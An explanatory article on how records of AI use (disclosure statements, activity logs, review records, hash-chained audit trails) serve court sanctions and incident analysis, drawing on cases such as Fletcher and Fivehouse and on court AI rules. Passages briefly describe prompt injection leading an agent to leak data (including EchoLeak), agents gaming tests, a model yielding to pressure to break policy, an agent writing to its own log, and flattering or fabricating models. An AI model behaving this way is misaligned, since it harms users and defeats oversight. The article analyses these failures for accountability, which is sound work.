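# Records of professionals' AI use as evidence in accountability and incident analysis

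## What counts as a record of AI use

Records of AI use are evidence of the part an artificial intelligence system played in a piece of professional work. Lawyers, doctors, financial firms and civil servants now use generative AI, software that produces text or images in response to a typed request (a prompt), for work that other people rely on. When that work turns out to be wrong, a judge, a regulator or a safety investigator has to establish what the software produced, what the professional did with it and why no one caught the error.

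The question became pressing after 2023. That year, lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief citing seven cases that ChatGPT had invented, and a federal judge issued the first standing order on AI in court filings. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026), writing for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cited a database that by February 2026 listed 239 cases of AI-invented material from lawyers in the United States. The errors had also become harder to spot, because the typical one was now a false quotation attributed to a real case.

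### A brief with sixteen false quotations

*Fletcher* is a good example of an investigation with poor records. Heather Hersh, a lawyer appealing a sanction against a colleague at her firm, filed a reply brief in which the judges found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact. In December 2025 they ordered her to explain whether and how she had checked it. She replied that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, and did not mention AI. The judges did not believe her and asked five more questions: when she had learned of the errors, which public versions she meant, whether she had used AI and how she had verified the citations, how the brief had misstated facts about the case's own history, and how "paraphrased summaries" had become quotations. She first admitted to using AI in her answers to these questions, and only for organising her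 arguments and breaking up long paragraphs.

The judges tested Hersh's story themselves. They read the summaries of her cited cases on the free legal databases she had named and found none of the false passages. Two other sources on her list were generative AI products. The judges concluded that AI had written much or all of the brief and that she had checked none of it, and they ordered her to pay $2,500. Their conclusion is convincing, but they reached it by elimination, and their order does not establish which tool wrote the quotations or what Hersh had asked it to do.

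A judge in that position would want to know:

- which AI tool worked on the document, in which version, and when;
- what the lawyer asked for, and what material she supplied;
- whether the false quotation was already in the tool's output or entered later, when somebody edited the draft;
- who checked the quotation, against what source, and what they did about the result;
- whether the client or a supervising lawyer knew that AI had a part in the work.

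Some judges now ask such questions directly. In a patent case the same month, Judge Julie A. Robinson ordered the lawyers for Lexos Media IP to name the AI platform and say whether their client knew about it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Slams Patent Lawyers for AI-Hallucinated Cites in Brief* (2025).

### Statements, logs and evidence of review

The answers to those questions come from three kinds of record: disclosure statements, activity logs and review records.

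A disclosure statement is a professional's declaration, made when handing over a piece of work or later when asked, that they did or did not use AI in it. A certification goes further, because a named person signs that they checked the work, for example its citations. Either one establishes who has accepted responsibility, and a false one is misconduct in itself. As evidence of what happened, though, both depend on the candour of the person with the most to lose. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina's *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), government lawyer Rudy Renfer first told the court in writing that the false quotations in his brief were a clerical error, the result of filing an unfinished draft. He did not mention AI there or in the prepared statement he read under oath at the hearing. When the judge questioned him about the false passages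 one by one, he testified that he had saved another document over his draft, panicked and used AI to catch up. The head of his office said this was the first he had heard of it.

An activity log is a record of an AI system's inputs, outputs and actions that software writes while the system runs, so it does not depend on anyone's later willingness to talk. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) counts as log material the user's prompts, the model's responses, its exchanges with other software, and details such as timestamps and error codes. For an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools such as a web browser, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) also calls for the inputs and outputs of every component, including the filters around the model, so that an investigator can tell which component contributed to the failure. A log of Hersh's sessions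 could have settled in minutes whether the quotations came from an AI tool, but it could not have shown the judges whether she read them before she filed.

What looks like an activity log may just be more AI output. *Stay traceable*, a guide from the research publisher Frontiers, sensibly tells researchers to record their prompts, model versions and dates, and to base the disclosure statement on that log. But it also supplies prompts that tell the chatbot to write the log entry at the end of a session. An entry written this way can contain the same errors as the chatbot's other output, and the guide itself warns that models lose track of earlier instructions in long conversations.

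A review record is evidence of how long a person spent on an AI output, what they edited, and whether they accepted or rejected it. The reviewer, or the software they work in, creates it between the AI's output and the final signature. In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, a Louisiana case covered in *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, a lawyer had the chatbot Claude draft a brief and gave the draft to a human law clerk, who found problems in it. The lawyer then relied on Claude alone to repair the brief, and Claude made up more material. A disclosure statement reading "drafted with AI, reviewed by a human" would have been true, and an activity log would have contained both rounds of output, but only a review record would have shown the failure, which was that nobody checked the second round. In *Records Management & Artificial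 Intelligence*, the Indiana Archives and Records Administration tells state employees to check AI outputs for veracity and accuracy and to be able to prove both, which is hard to do without a review record.

Logs and review records carry more weight as part of an audit trail, a time-ordered record of who created, changed or deleted what. An audit trail in this sense is tamper-evident, meaning that altering or deleting an entry leaves a detectable trace. A chat history that the user can delete without a trace is an activity log but not an audit trail. Some official guidance uses "audit trail" more loosely, for any feature that saves a user's queries, even one the user can switch off.

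### Assigning responsibility and finding causes

Investigators use these records to decide who is answerable for a failure, and to find out why it happened so that it does not happen again. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives both as reasons for collecting data on AI incidents, which are events in which the use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm.

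Accountability and incident analysis require different facts. To hold Renfer responsible, the court needed to know that he had used AI, had not checked the result and had sent the brief for filing. It held that a lawyer answers for his authorities "regardless of how they came to appear in the brief." Someone trying to prevent another such brief would care about the facts the court could set aside: the overwritten file, the several other filings he was working on, and the lack of any check in his office on a lawyer's draft before it was filed.

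Accountability and incident analysis can also conflict, because a frank account of a mistake helps the person looking for causes but is also evidence against the person who wrote it. People who expect blame therefore have a reason to record less. Most of the evidence on whether they do so comes from medicine. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician in England, was convicted of manslaughter over the death of a six-year-old patient. In January 2018 the General Medical Council, the UK regulator, won a court ruling that removed her from the medical register, though she won her own appeal that August. Many doctors believed that the written reflections trainees must keep about their own practice had counted against her. Her reflections were not used as evidence against her, though her appraiser's notes formed part of his witness statement. The belief still affected how doctors kept records.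 The law firm Capsticks' *70% of GPs say writing reflective notes is unsafe following Bawa-Garba* (2018) reports a poll of 400 general practitioners in which seven in ten called it unsafe to put such notes in writing, and 58% had changed how they recorded them.

*Cross-sectional exploration of the impact of the Dr Bawa-Garba case* (Medisauskaite, Potts and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence on the other side. It surveyed 474 doctors in England before, during and after the months in which she was off the register. Confidence that the regulator's disciplinary procedures were fair fell by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale, but the doctors' intention to reflect on their practice did not change. This conflicts less than it seems to with the poll, which was about how doctors wrote their reflections down, because doctors can keep reflecting while writing less. Neither study counted or read the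 notes themselves. The survey also compared different people at each stage, with only 71 after the appeal, and used data from a project that the regulator had funded.

Assurances from one body do not remove the fear, because another body may still obtain the record. The General Medical Council promised never to use reflections in its own investigations, but the doctors' magazine Pulse reported that it could not stop the courts from using them. Years later, a trainee interviewed for *‘I feel many of my reflections are forced’*, a study of international medical graduates in British general practice, still worried that "some smart lawyer somewhere can twist your words out of context."

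Changing what people expect may help. In *From blame to learning*, Badran, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) trained 70 head nurses at a Cairo hospital in "just culture", an approach that separates honest error from recklessness, and found that the 400 staff nurses in the study afterwards reported errors more often and more accurately. The study had no comparison group and relied on questionnaires, so the large effects deserve some caution. American aviation goes further by giving safety reports their own channel. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how NASA collects confidential reports on behalf of the aviation regulator, and how reporting systems in the sector offer limited immunity from enforcement. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that confidential reporting could bring similar gains for AI, but that accountability will still need government intervention.

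### Who can demand a record, and how long it lasts

A professional's chat log has no such separate channel. It is the same file whoever asks for it, and in a lawsuit the other side may ask for it during discovery, the stage when each side can demand relevant records from the other. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) explains that an opponent's AI log is appealing because it is "a candid, time-stamped record of theories considered and abandoned."

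The main protection for records of AI use is the work-product rule, which usually lets a party withhold material that it or its lawyers prepared for litigation. Haynes Boone's *Work Product Protection Can Extend to a Litigant’s AI Conversations* covers a Texas ruling that gives the usual limit, which is that the protection lapses when someone discloses the material to an adversary or in a way that makes it substantially more likely to reach one. Courts disagree about whether typing into a commercial chatbot is such a disclosure. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* contrasts two rulings from the same day. In one, a federal judge reasoned that AI programs "are tools, not persons" and left the protection in place. In the other, a New York judge gave no protection to documents that a criminal defendant had produced with an outside AI tool. Until higher courts settle the question,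 a lawyer who keeps a full log cannot be sure that it will stay private.

The log must also still exist when someone asks for it. A retention period is the time for which an organisation must keep a record. Once a lawsuit is expected, the duty to preserve evidence overrides that period. If a party destroys a record, a court may draw an adverse inference, concluding that the record would have hurt that party's case. For public bodies, the Washington State Archives' *How Long Do Generative AI Records Need to Be Kept?* (2024) rejects a single retention period for all AI records. The period depends on a record's content and function, just as paper documents don't share one period because they are all letter-sized.

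### Whether a prompt is a record at all

Retention periods apply only to records, and public archives disagree about whether a prompt is one. The Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024) states that if an exchange with generative AI relates to public business, both the input and the output are public records, even when the employee used a personal account. The University of Washington treats a prompt as a record by analogy with text that an employee types into an email.

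Under the US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), an agency's use of an AI platform does not in itself create federal records. The material's status depends on whether officials then rely on it in a decision, circulate it or save it in an agency system. In one of the guidance's examples, an employee asks an AI tool questions for a white paper, then changes topic and never uses the answers, so her exchanges are probably not records. In another, an agency logs everything its staff do on its AI platform, and the log becomes a record when the security department captures part of it to investigate an employee.

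The log does not become a record until someone investigates a failure, and the National Archives lets agencies dispose of non-records without an approved schedule, so an agency may have deleted the log before the investigation starts. The memorandum does not cover discovery in lawsuits, where a document can matter whether or not archivists class it as a record.

The two camps differ less in practice than in their definitions. The National Archives of Australia, in guidance updated in September 2026, classes all AI-generated content that agencies create or receive as Commonwealth records, but it considers most logs of prompts and responses low in value and fit for routine deletion. The University of Washington treats prompts and outputs as drafts that staff need to keep only while they are useful. Under the US federal schedules, an agency may destroy an "intermediary" record, which it used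 to create another record, as soon as the later record exists. The agency can therefore delete the prompt that produced a first draft on the day the final version is ready, but errors tend to surface later. In *Fletcher*, three months passed between the filing of the brief and the court's first order about it.

The Australian guidance warns that keeping everything raises storage costs, makes important documents harder to find, prolongs the exposure of sensitive information and slows freedom-of-information requests. It instead advises agencies to keep more of the prompts, source data and logs the more they rely on AI in reaching a decision, and more still when AI agents act on their own. Staff who accept AI text without checking it should label it as AI-generated and unconfirmed, which amounts to a small review record. The City of Seattle addresses record-keeping through purchasing. Its policy,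 which the local-government adviser MRSC quotes, requires every approved AI tool to support the export of all prompts and outputs.

A sliding scale still depends on someone judging a document's importance when they write it. A wrong figure in a routine memo becomes important only when someone acts on it, and by then the agency may have legitimately deleted the prompt that produced it.

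## The records needed to find the cause of a failure

To decide which records to keep, an organisation needs to know how an investigator would use them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, identifies the records that would help confirm or rule out each possible cause of an AI agent's failure. Its approach draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace causes from one person's slip back to the practices of the whole organisation.

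### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

System factors are causes that the developer builds into an AI system before anyone uses it. They include the training data, the training method, the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its users and tools). A fault in any of these can affect every user at once. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people. OpenAI had full access to the system, but its later account offered only the hypothesis that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, combined to cause the problem.

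Contextual factors are the conditions of a particular use: the task, the tools and the information available. In one of the paper's examples, a customer-service agent normally looks up a customer's past orders before giving advice. When the order database limits the number of requests, the agent cannot see the orders and gives generic advice, although nothing is wrong with the model.

The system makes a cognitive error when it overlooks an input, misunderstands it, chooses a bad course of action or carries out a good one badly. The term describes behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind. System and contextual factors cause these errors, which come just before the harm.

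One failure can have several causes. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The page was hostile, the agent treated its text as a command, and the developer's filter let the text through. The developer can improve the filter, and the company that uses the agent can block the site.

The evidence also falls into three groups. Activity logs hold prompts, responses, the material the system read and its written reasoning. System documentation and access covers the exact model version, its settings, a log of the developer's changes between versions and, in serious cases, supervised access to the model. Tool information covers each tool's version, permissions and errors, and its state before and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. An investigator needs several kinds of record because a user's prompt is evidence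 only about context, and a change log only about the system. Written reasoning can bear on all three kinds of cause, but it does not always match how the model reached its answer.

In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant that allowed an email with hidden instructions to make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. From the public advisories, Ezell and his co-authors could tell that Copilot's filters had missed the instructions, but not whether the model had mistaken them for the user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but without the logs and the change log, nobody outside the company can judge how well the fix addresses the cause.

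### A missing blood thinner

The same method works for a simple drafting tool. In an invented case, a 71-year-old woman is in hospital with pneumonia. On the evening of the third day, she develops an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, and her doctors start her on apixaban, a blood thinner. On the sixth day, an AI tool reads her notes and drafts a discharge summary, which a junior doctor edits and signs. The signed summary does not mention apixaban. Her family doctor never renews the prescription, and three weeks later she has a stroke.

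Omissions are a common fault in AI-written summaries. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, cite an evaluation of 147 such summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only five invented statements. They also built a program to find omissions and ran it on 25 AI-written accounts of hospital stays. It flagged an average of 5.6 omissions per account that at least one of two reviewing doctors confirmed as clinically meaningful. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries, one by AI and one by a physician, without knowing which was which. They rated the AI versions about as correct as the physicians' but less complete.

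Five explanations fit the signed summary equally well:

- **The source data lacked the drug.** The doctors prescribed apixaban in a pharmacy system that the AI tool does not read, and nobody mentioned it in the notes.
- **A doctor copied an old note forward.** The notes for days four and five reuse the text from day two, so their medication list is older than the prescription.
- **The model dropped it.** Apixaban was in the notes but did not reach the draft.
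- **A model update changed the tool's behaviour.** Apixaban was in the notes, and the previous version of the model would have kept it.
- **The clinician deleted it.** The draft listed apixaban, and the junior doctor removed the line, perhaps by accident.

| Explanation | Apixaban in the tool's input? | Apixaban in the draft? | Record that separates it from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data lacked it | No | No | The stored input, compared with the pharmacy system and the history of the notes |
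| Old note copied forward | No, only an outdated list | No | The history of the notes, showing when the list was new and who reused it |
| Model dropped it | Yes | No | The stored input and draft, plus earlier drafts with the same fault |
| Model update | Yes | No | The model version and change log, plus drafts from before and after the update |
| Clinician deleted it | Yes | Yes | The edit history, with the user and the time |

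An investigator would first compare the draft with the signed version. If the draft lists apixaban, the junior doctor removed it. If it does not, the investigator checks the stored input. If apixaban is missing there too, the model did not omit it, and the history of the notes shows whether someone reused old text or the drug was never entered. A hospital can make its software flag copied passages to address reused text, or connect the pharmacy system to the tool if the drug was never entered.

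The hardest causes to tell apart are a model that has always omitted such drugs and one that started omitting them after an update, because a single failed draft looks the same in both cases. The investigator needs other patients' drafts from before and after the update. If apixaban was missing from two of 200 relevant drafts before the update and from 18 of 200 after it, the update is the likely cause, unless the hospital changed something else in the same week. The change log and the hospital's configuration records would help show whether it did.

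Under the framework, the pharmacy gap and the copied note are contextual factors, the dropped drug is a cognitive error, and the update is a system factor. The framework has no category for the junior doctor's deletion because it explains only what an AI system did, not what a person did with the output. Professional work therefore also needs review records. Even when the doctor deleted nothing, they are needed to show whether she checked the medication list before she signed.

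Edits alone don't show the cause of an error either. Suppose the junior doctor had noticed the gap and typed apixaban back in, making the case a near miss. The edit history would show the correction, but not whether the drug was missing from the model's input or the model left it out. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 patient encounters in which an AI product drafted the note. They estimate that over 45% of the notes clinicians edited contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. Such changes are often legitimate, because clinicians know things that nobody recorded. A hospital that counted every added fact as a model error would blame the model for leaving out many facts that were not in its input.

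The hospital may also be unable to finish the investigation alone. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) compares what different investigators can collect after the same incident. A firm that deploys someone else's model can gather prompts, logs and retrieved documents, but not the model itself. In the apixaban case, the hospital could use its own files to identify a deletion or a gap in the notes, but it would need the vendor's help to establish what changed in an update.

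### The minimum record

The table implies a minimum record for each AI-assisted document:

- the complete input, including which notes the tool read and in which versions;
- the output as the tool first produced it;
- the exact model version, since a product name can cover several;
- the settings, including the prompt template and the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words;
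- the time of each step;
- the user;
- the edits;
- the final version.

The hospital has to keep all this for every summary, including the many that cause no harm, or it will have nothing to compare a bad draft with.

Settings are easy to overlook. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* compares two copies of one model that were trained to write discharge instructions, one with a 21-word prompt and the other with a 587-word prompt. For a patient on the blood thinners warfarin and Lovenox, the copy with the short prompt left out every medication, while the copy with the long prompt included both blood thinners. An investigator who knew only the name of the base model would have missed the difference in prompts. The model was small and is now old, and the paper presents the case as an illustration without estimating how often such errors occur.

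Investigating an AI agent's failure requires a longer record, because agents take many steps and each affects the next. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends describing the whole path to the failure, including message histories, connected systems and execution logs. It also acknowledges that this is in tension with data-protection rules that tell organisations to hold as little personal data as possible.

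There is some evidence that the extra detail helps. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) presents a test in which a program reads the record of a failed job by several cooperating agents, then must name the agent responsible and the step where things went wrong. According to *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), full records that included the agents' inputs and context improved results by up to 76.5% over records of outputs alone. That figure is not the typical gain, but the comparison supports keeping inputs as well as outputs.

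*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) also proposes recording human decisions about the system, such as who approved a new version and on what conditions. In one scenario, a hospital group notices delayed follow-up after abnormal test results, often where an AI assistant had drafted the visit note. Its safety team needs to know which version of the assistant and which templates were in use, and how often clinicians accepted drafts with minimal edits. It also needs the approval records, because the group had moved from a limited trial to wider use.

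These arguments about design do not show that organisations keep such records. Ojewale and colleagues write that the details are often scattered across vendor documents, configuration files and emails, or that nobody recorded them, but they illustrate this with invented scenarios, not a survey. Ezell and colleagues expected their scheme to depend largely on voluntary adoption. They noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. Legal retention periods, covered in a later section, apply to only some of this material.

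### Why rerunning the prompt is a poor substitute

A hospital without a stored draft might try to recreate it by giving the tool the same patient's notes again. But the notes may have changed since then, and a corrected medication list would hide the original gap. The model may have changed too. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud providers can silently put a new version behind the same model name.

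Even an unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports an experiment that sent one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The temperature was set to zero, so the model always chose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), yet it produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

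The cause was the number of other requests on the server. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. When two words are almost equally probable, that tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the later text builds on that word.

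The researchers then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, their improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Exact replay is therefore possible but slower, and it requires the original input and settings and the ability to run the same model version.

A single rerun can also wrongly suggest that the model was not at fault. If the model omits apixaban from one draft in ten, a rerun has a 90% chance of including the drug. Running the stored input a hundred times on the original version of the model would be more useful, because it would show roughly how often the omission occurs. The investigator would still need the original draft to know what the junior doctor saw.

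### Hash chains

The people who hold these records may have reasons to change them. A hash chain makes such changes detectable, and Ojewale and colleagues use one in their software. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, a change of one letter gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second text to match a given code. Each entry's code also depends on the code before it:

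hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ, timeᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, hᵢ is the code for entry i, and hᵢ₋₁ is the code for the previous entry. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value. The table applies this to the apixaban case with invented four-character codes. Real codes are much longer.

| Entry | Time | Original record | Stored code | Code recalculated after someone alters entry 2 |
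|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02 | AI tool drafts summary, apixaban listed | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:09 | Junior doctor deletes apixaban | b40a | e93d |
| 3 | 14:11 | Junior doctor signs summary | 52f8 | 0d67 |

If someone later rewrites entry 2 as "Junior doctor corrects a spelling mistake", an auditor can find the alteration by recalculating the codes from the beginning. Entry 1 still matches, but entry 2 now gives e93d instead of b40a. Replacing the stored b40a with e93d would not hide the change, because the code for entry 3 depends on b40a and would no longer match. To hide it, the forger would have to recalculate every later code as well.

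This protection adds little processing time. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) reports tens of microseconds per entry for a similar system, which detected every alteration in 2,000 randomised trials. That detection rate follows from the mathematics, so the trials mainly show that the software has no obvious bugs.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026) warns that a forger who controls the whole log can still defeat the chain by deleting it or building a new one. A replacement chain can be detected if the latest code is signed at intervals or a copy is stored with a separate trusted service, because the codes will not match. Entries recorded since the last signature or copy can still be replaced without detection. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor who recalculates the chain can also confirm that nobody has cut it short. This is true only if the auditor knows from another source how the chain should end,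 because removing the last few entries leaves a shorter chain in which every code is correct.

A hash chain also cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded, or an entry that was false from the start. If the junior doctor was using a colleague's login, the chain will preserve the wrong name. An AI agent that can write to its own log poses the same problem (see the section on OpenAI's agents). An intact chain establishes the order of events, but Ojewale and colleagues stress that it does not show that one event caused another.

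### What final scores hide

Developers who test AI agents face a similar problem, because most tests report only whether the agent passed or failed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which the logs contradicted the score or showed something the score left out. Some agents passed by finding the answers online or by copying a fix from a later version of the code they were supposed to repair. Others scored too low because of faults in the test. One grading bug understated the performance of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Customer-service agents also made costly mistakes, such as refunding or charging customers more than twice the correct amount.

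Kirgis and colleagues' main case study is τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers while following a written company policy. They read the logs of 13 models and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine the expected answer conflicted with the policy, in eight the instructions were ambiguous, and in eight the database or the grading was wrong. When they removed the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed correctly on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the agents had scored almost nothing on the faulty tasks.

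Some of that rise came from the method, because the researchers began their search with tasks that nearly every agent had failed. But a team at Amazon had separately flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which the researchers also flagged, so most of the faults are probably real. An investigator with only the scores would have blamed the agents for errors in the test.

The logs also showed a difference between two agents with similar overall scores, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break company policy, and GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An airline choosing between them would want to know that before deploying one. Both models are now old, and 13 tasks is a small sample, so the method of checking logs matters more here than which model did better.

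Kirgis and colleagues argue that this reading would still be necessary even with better tests, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find and some warning signs never appear in the result. For example, an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gets the same score as one that never considered it.

A more serious objection is that logs take a long time to read, since a single one can run to a million tokens. Kirgis and colleagues used AI models to help search for faulty tasks, then checked each task by hand. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33. The models caught nearly all of the 25 faulty tasks on the researchers' own list, but about a third of GPT-5's flags and a quarter of Claude's were false alarms. A hospital that used AI to search thousands of drafts for missing drugs would likewise need clinicians to check what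 it found.

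## Disclosure rules for lawyers, judges and police

Courts began writing rules for lawyers' use of AI in 2023. Many require a statement from the lawyer, while others only advise caution or restate existing duties. Very few require lawyers to keep the prompts, outputs or drafts that an investigator would need.

Judge Brantley Starr, of the federal district court for northern Texas, issued the first of these rules on 30 May 2023, three days after the New York Times reported on the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*. It was a standing order, meaning that it applied to every case before him. Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023) quote its main passage in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* Every lawyer joining a case, and everyone representing themselves, had to file a certificate attesting either that generative AI would draft no part of any filing, or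 that a human would check whatever it drafted against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. Starr would strike the filings of anyone who failed to file the certificate.

Lawyers filed this certificate at the start of a case, before they had written most of their briefs. Because it was a promise about future work, a judge could not use it to determine whether AI had drafted a particular document. But the certificate made it harder for a lawyer to claim ignorance later.

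Other courts followed within weeks, each with its own wording:

| Date in 2023 | Judge or court | Tools covered | What the filer must state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May | Judge Starr, northern Texas | Generative AI | That AI will draft nothing, or that a human will check what it drafts |
| 6 June | Judge Baylson, eastern Pennsylvania | Any AI | That AI was used, and that every citation is accurate |
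| 8 June | Magistrate Judge Fuentes, northern Illinois | Generative AI | Which tool, and how the filer used it |
| 8 June | Judge Vaden, Court of International Trade | Generative AI | Which program, which passages it drafted, and that no confidential business information leaked |
| 23 June | Court of King's Bench, Manitoba | Any AI | How the filer used AI |
| 26 June | Supreme Court of Yukon | Any AI | Which tool, and for what purpose |

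Vaden's order would help an investigator most, because the lawyer had to mark the AI-drafted passages when she filed them. None of the six told lawyers to keep their prompts or the AI's original text.

### How many courts have rules

By February 2024, Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* counted 23 standing orders on AI, from about 2% of the more than 1,600 federal district and magistrate judges. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* now reports that hundreds of state and federal judges have some form of order, rule or guidance.

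In June 2026, the law firm Ropes & Gray's searchable list, *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, had 145 entries that required disclosure, verification or both, five that prohibited AI, and 357 that suggested caution. The list includes court decisions as well as orders, and an entry can fall under several headings, so these are not counts of judges. It also puts disclosure and verification under one heading, although a court can tell lawyers to check their citations without asking them to mention AI.

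Even the bans rely on the lawyer's word, and they have exceptions. Michelle Yeary surveyed such orders for the Drug and Device Law blog in April 2026. One, from the Western District of North Carolina, requires a certificate with each filing that the lawyer used no AI to research it, other than the AI built into traditional legal research tools. Judge Newman in southern Ohio prohibits using AI to prepare any filing but exempts legal and internet search engines and Microsoft's office products. That exemption is now wide, because Microsoft's products include the Copilot assistant.

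### What lawyers must certify

Three current texts show how far the rules differ. Judge Nina Wang, of the federal district court in Colorado, requires every filing to include a certificate "signed by all individuals who contributed to the drafting of the filing," whether or not anyone used AI. If AI drafted any of the language, even language that someone later rewrote, each signer must certify that the filer or another human checked it for accuracy and that the citations are real. A junior lawyer who used a chatbot therefore has to put that in writing where her supervisor can see it. In *Fivehouse*, by contrast, the head of the office learned of Renfer's AI use only when Renfer testified.

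Florida's two largest judicial circuits adopted a narrower duty in January 2026. Esquire Solutions' *Florida Trial Courts Demand Disclosure of AI Use in Pleadings* quotes the wording for Miami-Dade County, which begins, "Generative artificial intelligence was used in the preparation of this filing." The lawyer then certifies that she has independently verified the facts and citations. The version for neighbouring Broward County also covers paraphrases, as well as quotations, which were the main problem in *Fletcher*. Violations can lead to fines and referral to the Florida Bar. Neither form requires the lawyer to name the tool she used. Only lawyers who used AI must include the statement, so its absence doesn't show whether a lawyer used no AI or failed to disclose it.

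New York's state courts chose the opposite policy. Under Part 161 of their rules, in force since 1 June 2026, lawyers and parties "should not be required" to disclose AI use when they submit papers, because their duties are the same whatever tools they used (New York State Unified Court System, *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts*, 2026). Judges who want a rule of their own may adopt a model text, under which signing a paper certifies that the signer has reviewed it carefully and that it contains no invented cases or other fabricated material. A signature on a New York brief therefore identifies who is responsible for it, but not whether AI was used.

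In practice, disclosure rules in New York vary by judge. The model text is optional, and Mondaq's *New York's Part 161* warns that many judges sitting in the state have stricter rules. Before Part 161, for example, Justice Nancy Bannon required lawyers to name the program they used and identify the parts of each document it drafted. A bill in the state senate would make disclosure compulsory.

A few courts ask how lawyers checked their AI-assisted filings. John Cronan, a federal judge in Manhattan, requires each lawyer who signs one to describe in detail the steps taken to verify it. Of the certificates discussed here, his comes closest to a review record. It is still the lawyer's own account, written after the work, but a judge can question her more easily about specific steps than about a general assurance that she checked everything.

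Starr's district now has a rule that applies to cases before all its judges. According to Yeary, a lawyer who prepares a brief with generative AI must disclose this on the first page, and the judge may then direct the lawyer to identify the specific parts. To do so accurately, the lawyer must remember what the AI wrote or have a saved copy of it.

### Orders to keep prompts

Two judges in northern California require lawyers to keep records. The earlier text is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Standing Order for Civil Cases Before Magistrate Judge Peter H. Kang* (2023). Under it, lawyers must label any document that an AI tool helped draft and keep records that let them identify the AI-drafted passages if the court asks. They must also be able to prove that they complied, for example by keeping all the prompts they sent to outside AI tools.

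That second duty comes in a passage on confidentiality. Kang was concerned that the owner of a public AI tool might keep whatever lawyers typed into it, and a file of prompts would show whether they had typed in protected material. His standing order exempts ordinary legal research and word-processing software. eDiscovery Today's *Changes from the Model Protective Order to Address AI Rejected by Court* (2026) reports that the order was still in use in May 2026, when Kang refused to add AI terms to a confidentiality order because the standing order already covered the subject.

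The same court's *Standing Order for Civil Cases Before District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín* (2025) has a shorter and broader rule, which requires lawyers to keep every prompt they give a generative AI tool in case the prompts matter later.

Neither order sets a retention period or requires the records to be tamper-evident, so a lawyer could comply by pasting her prompts into an ordinary document. Martínez-Olguín's order also mentions only prompts. If Hersh had saved only her prompts, the judges in *Fletcher* would have known what she asked for, but not whether the false quotations were in the AI's answer. Kang's requirement to identify AI-drafted passages is more useful here, because the easiest way to meet it is to save the output.

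These orders are rare enough that EDRM's *Judicial Orders*, a table kept by an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence, has no column for duties to keep records. It has columns for duties to disclose, certify, check accuracy and protect confidentiality, among others, and it lists Kang's requirement in a column for points of interest.

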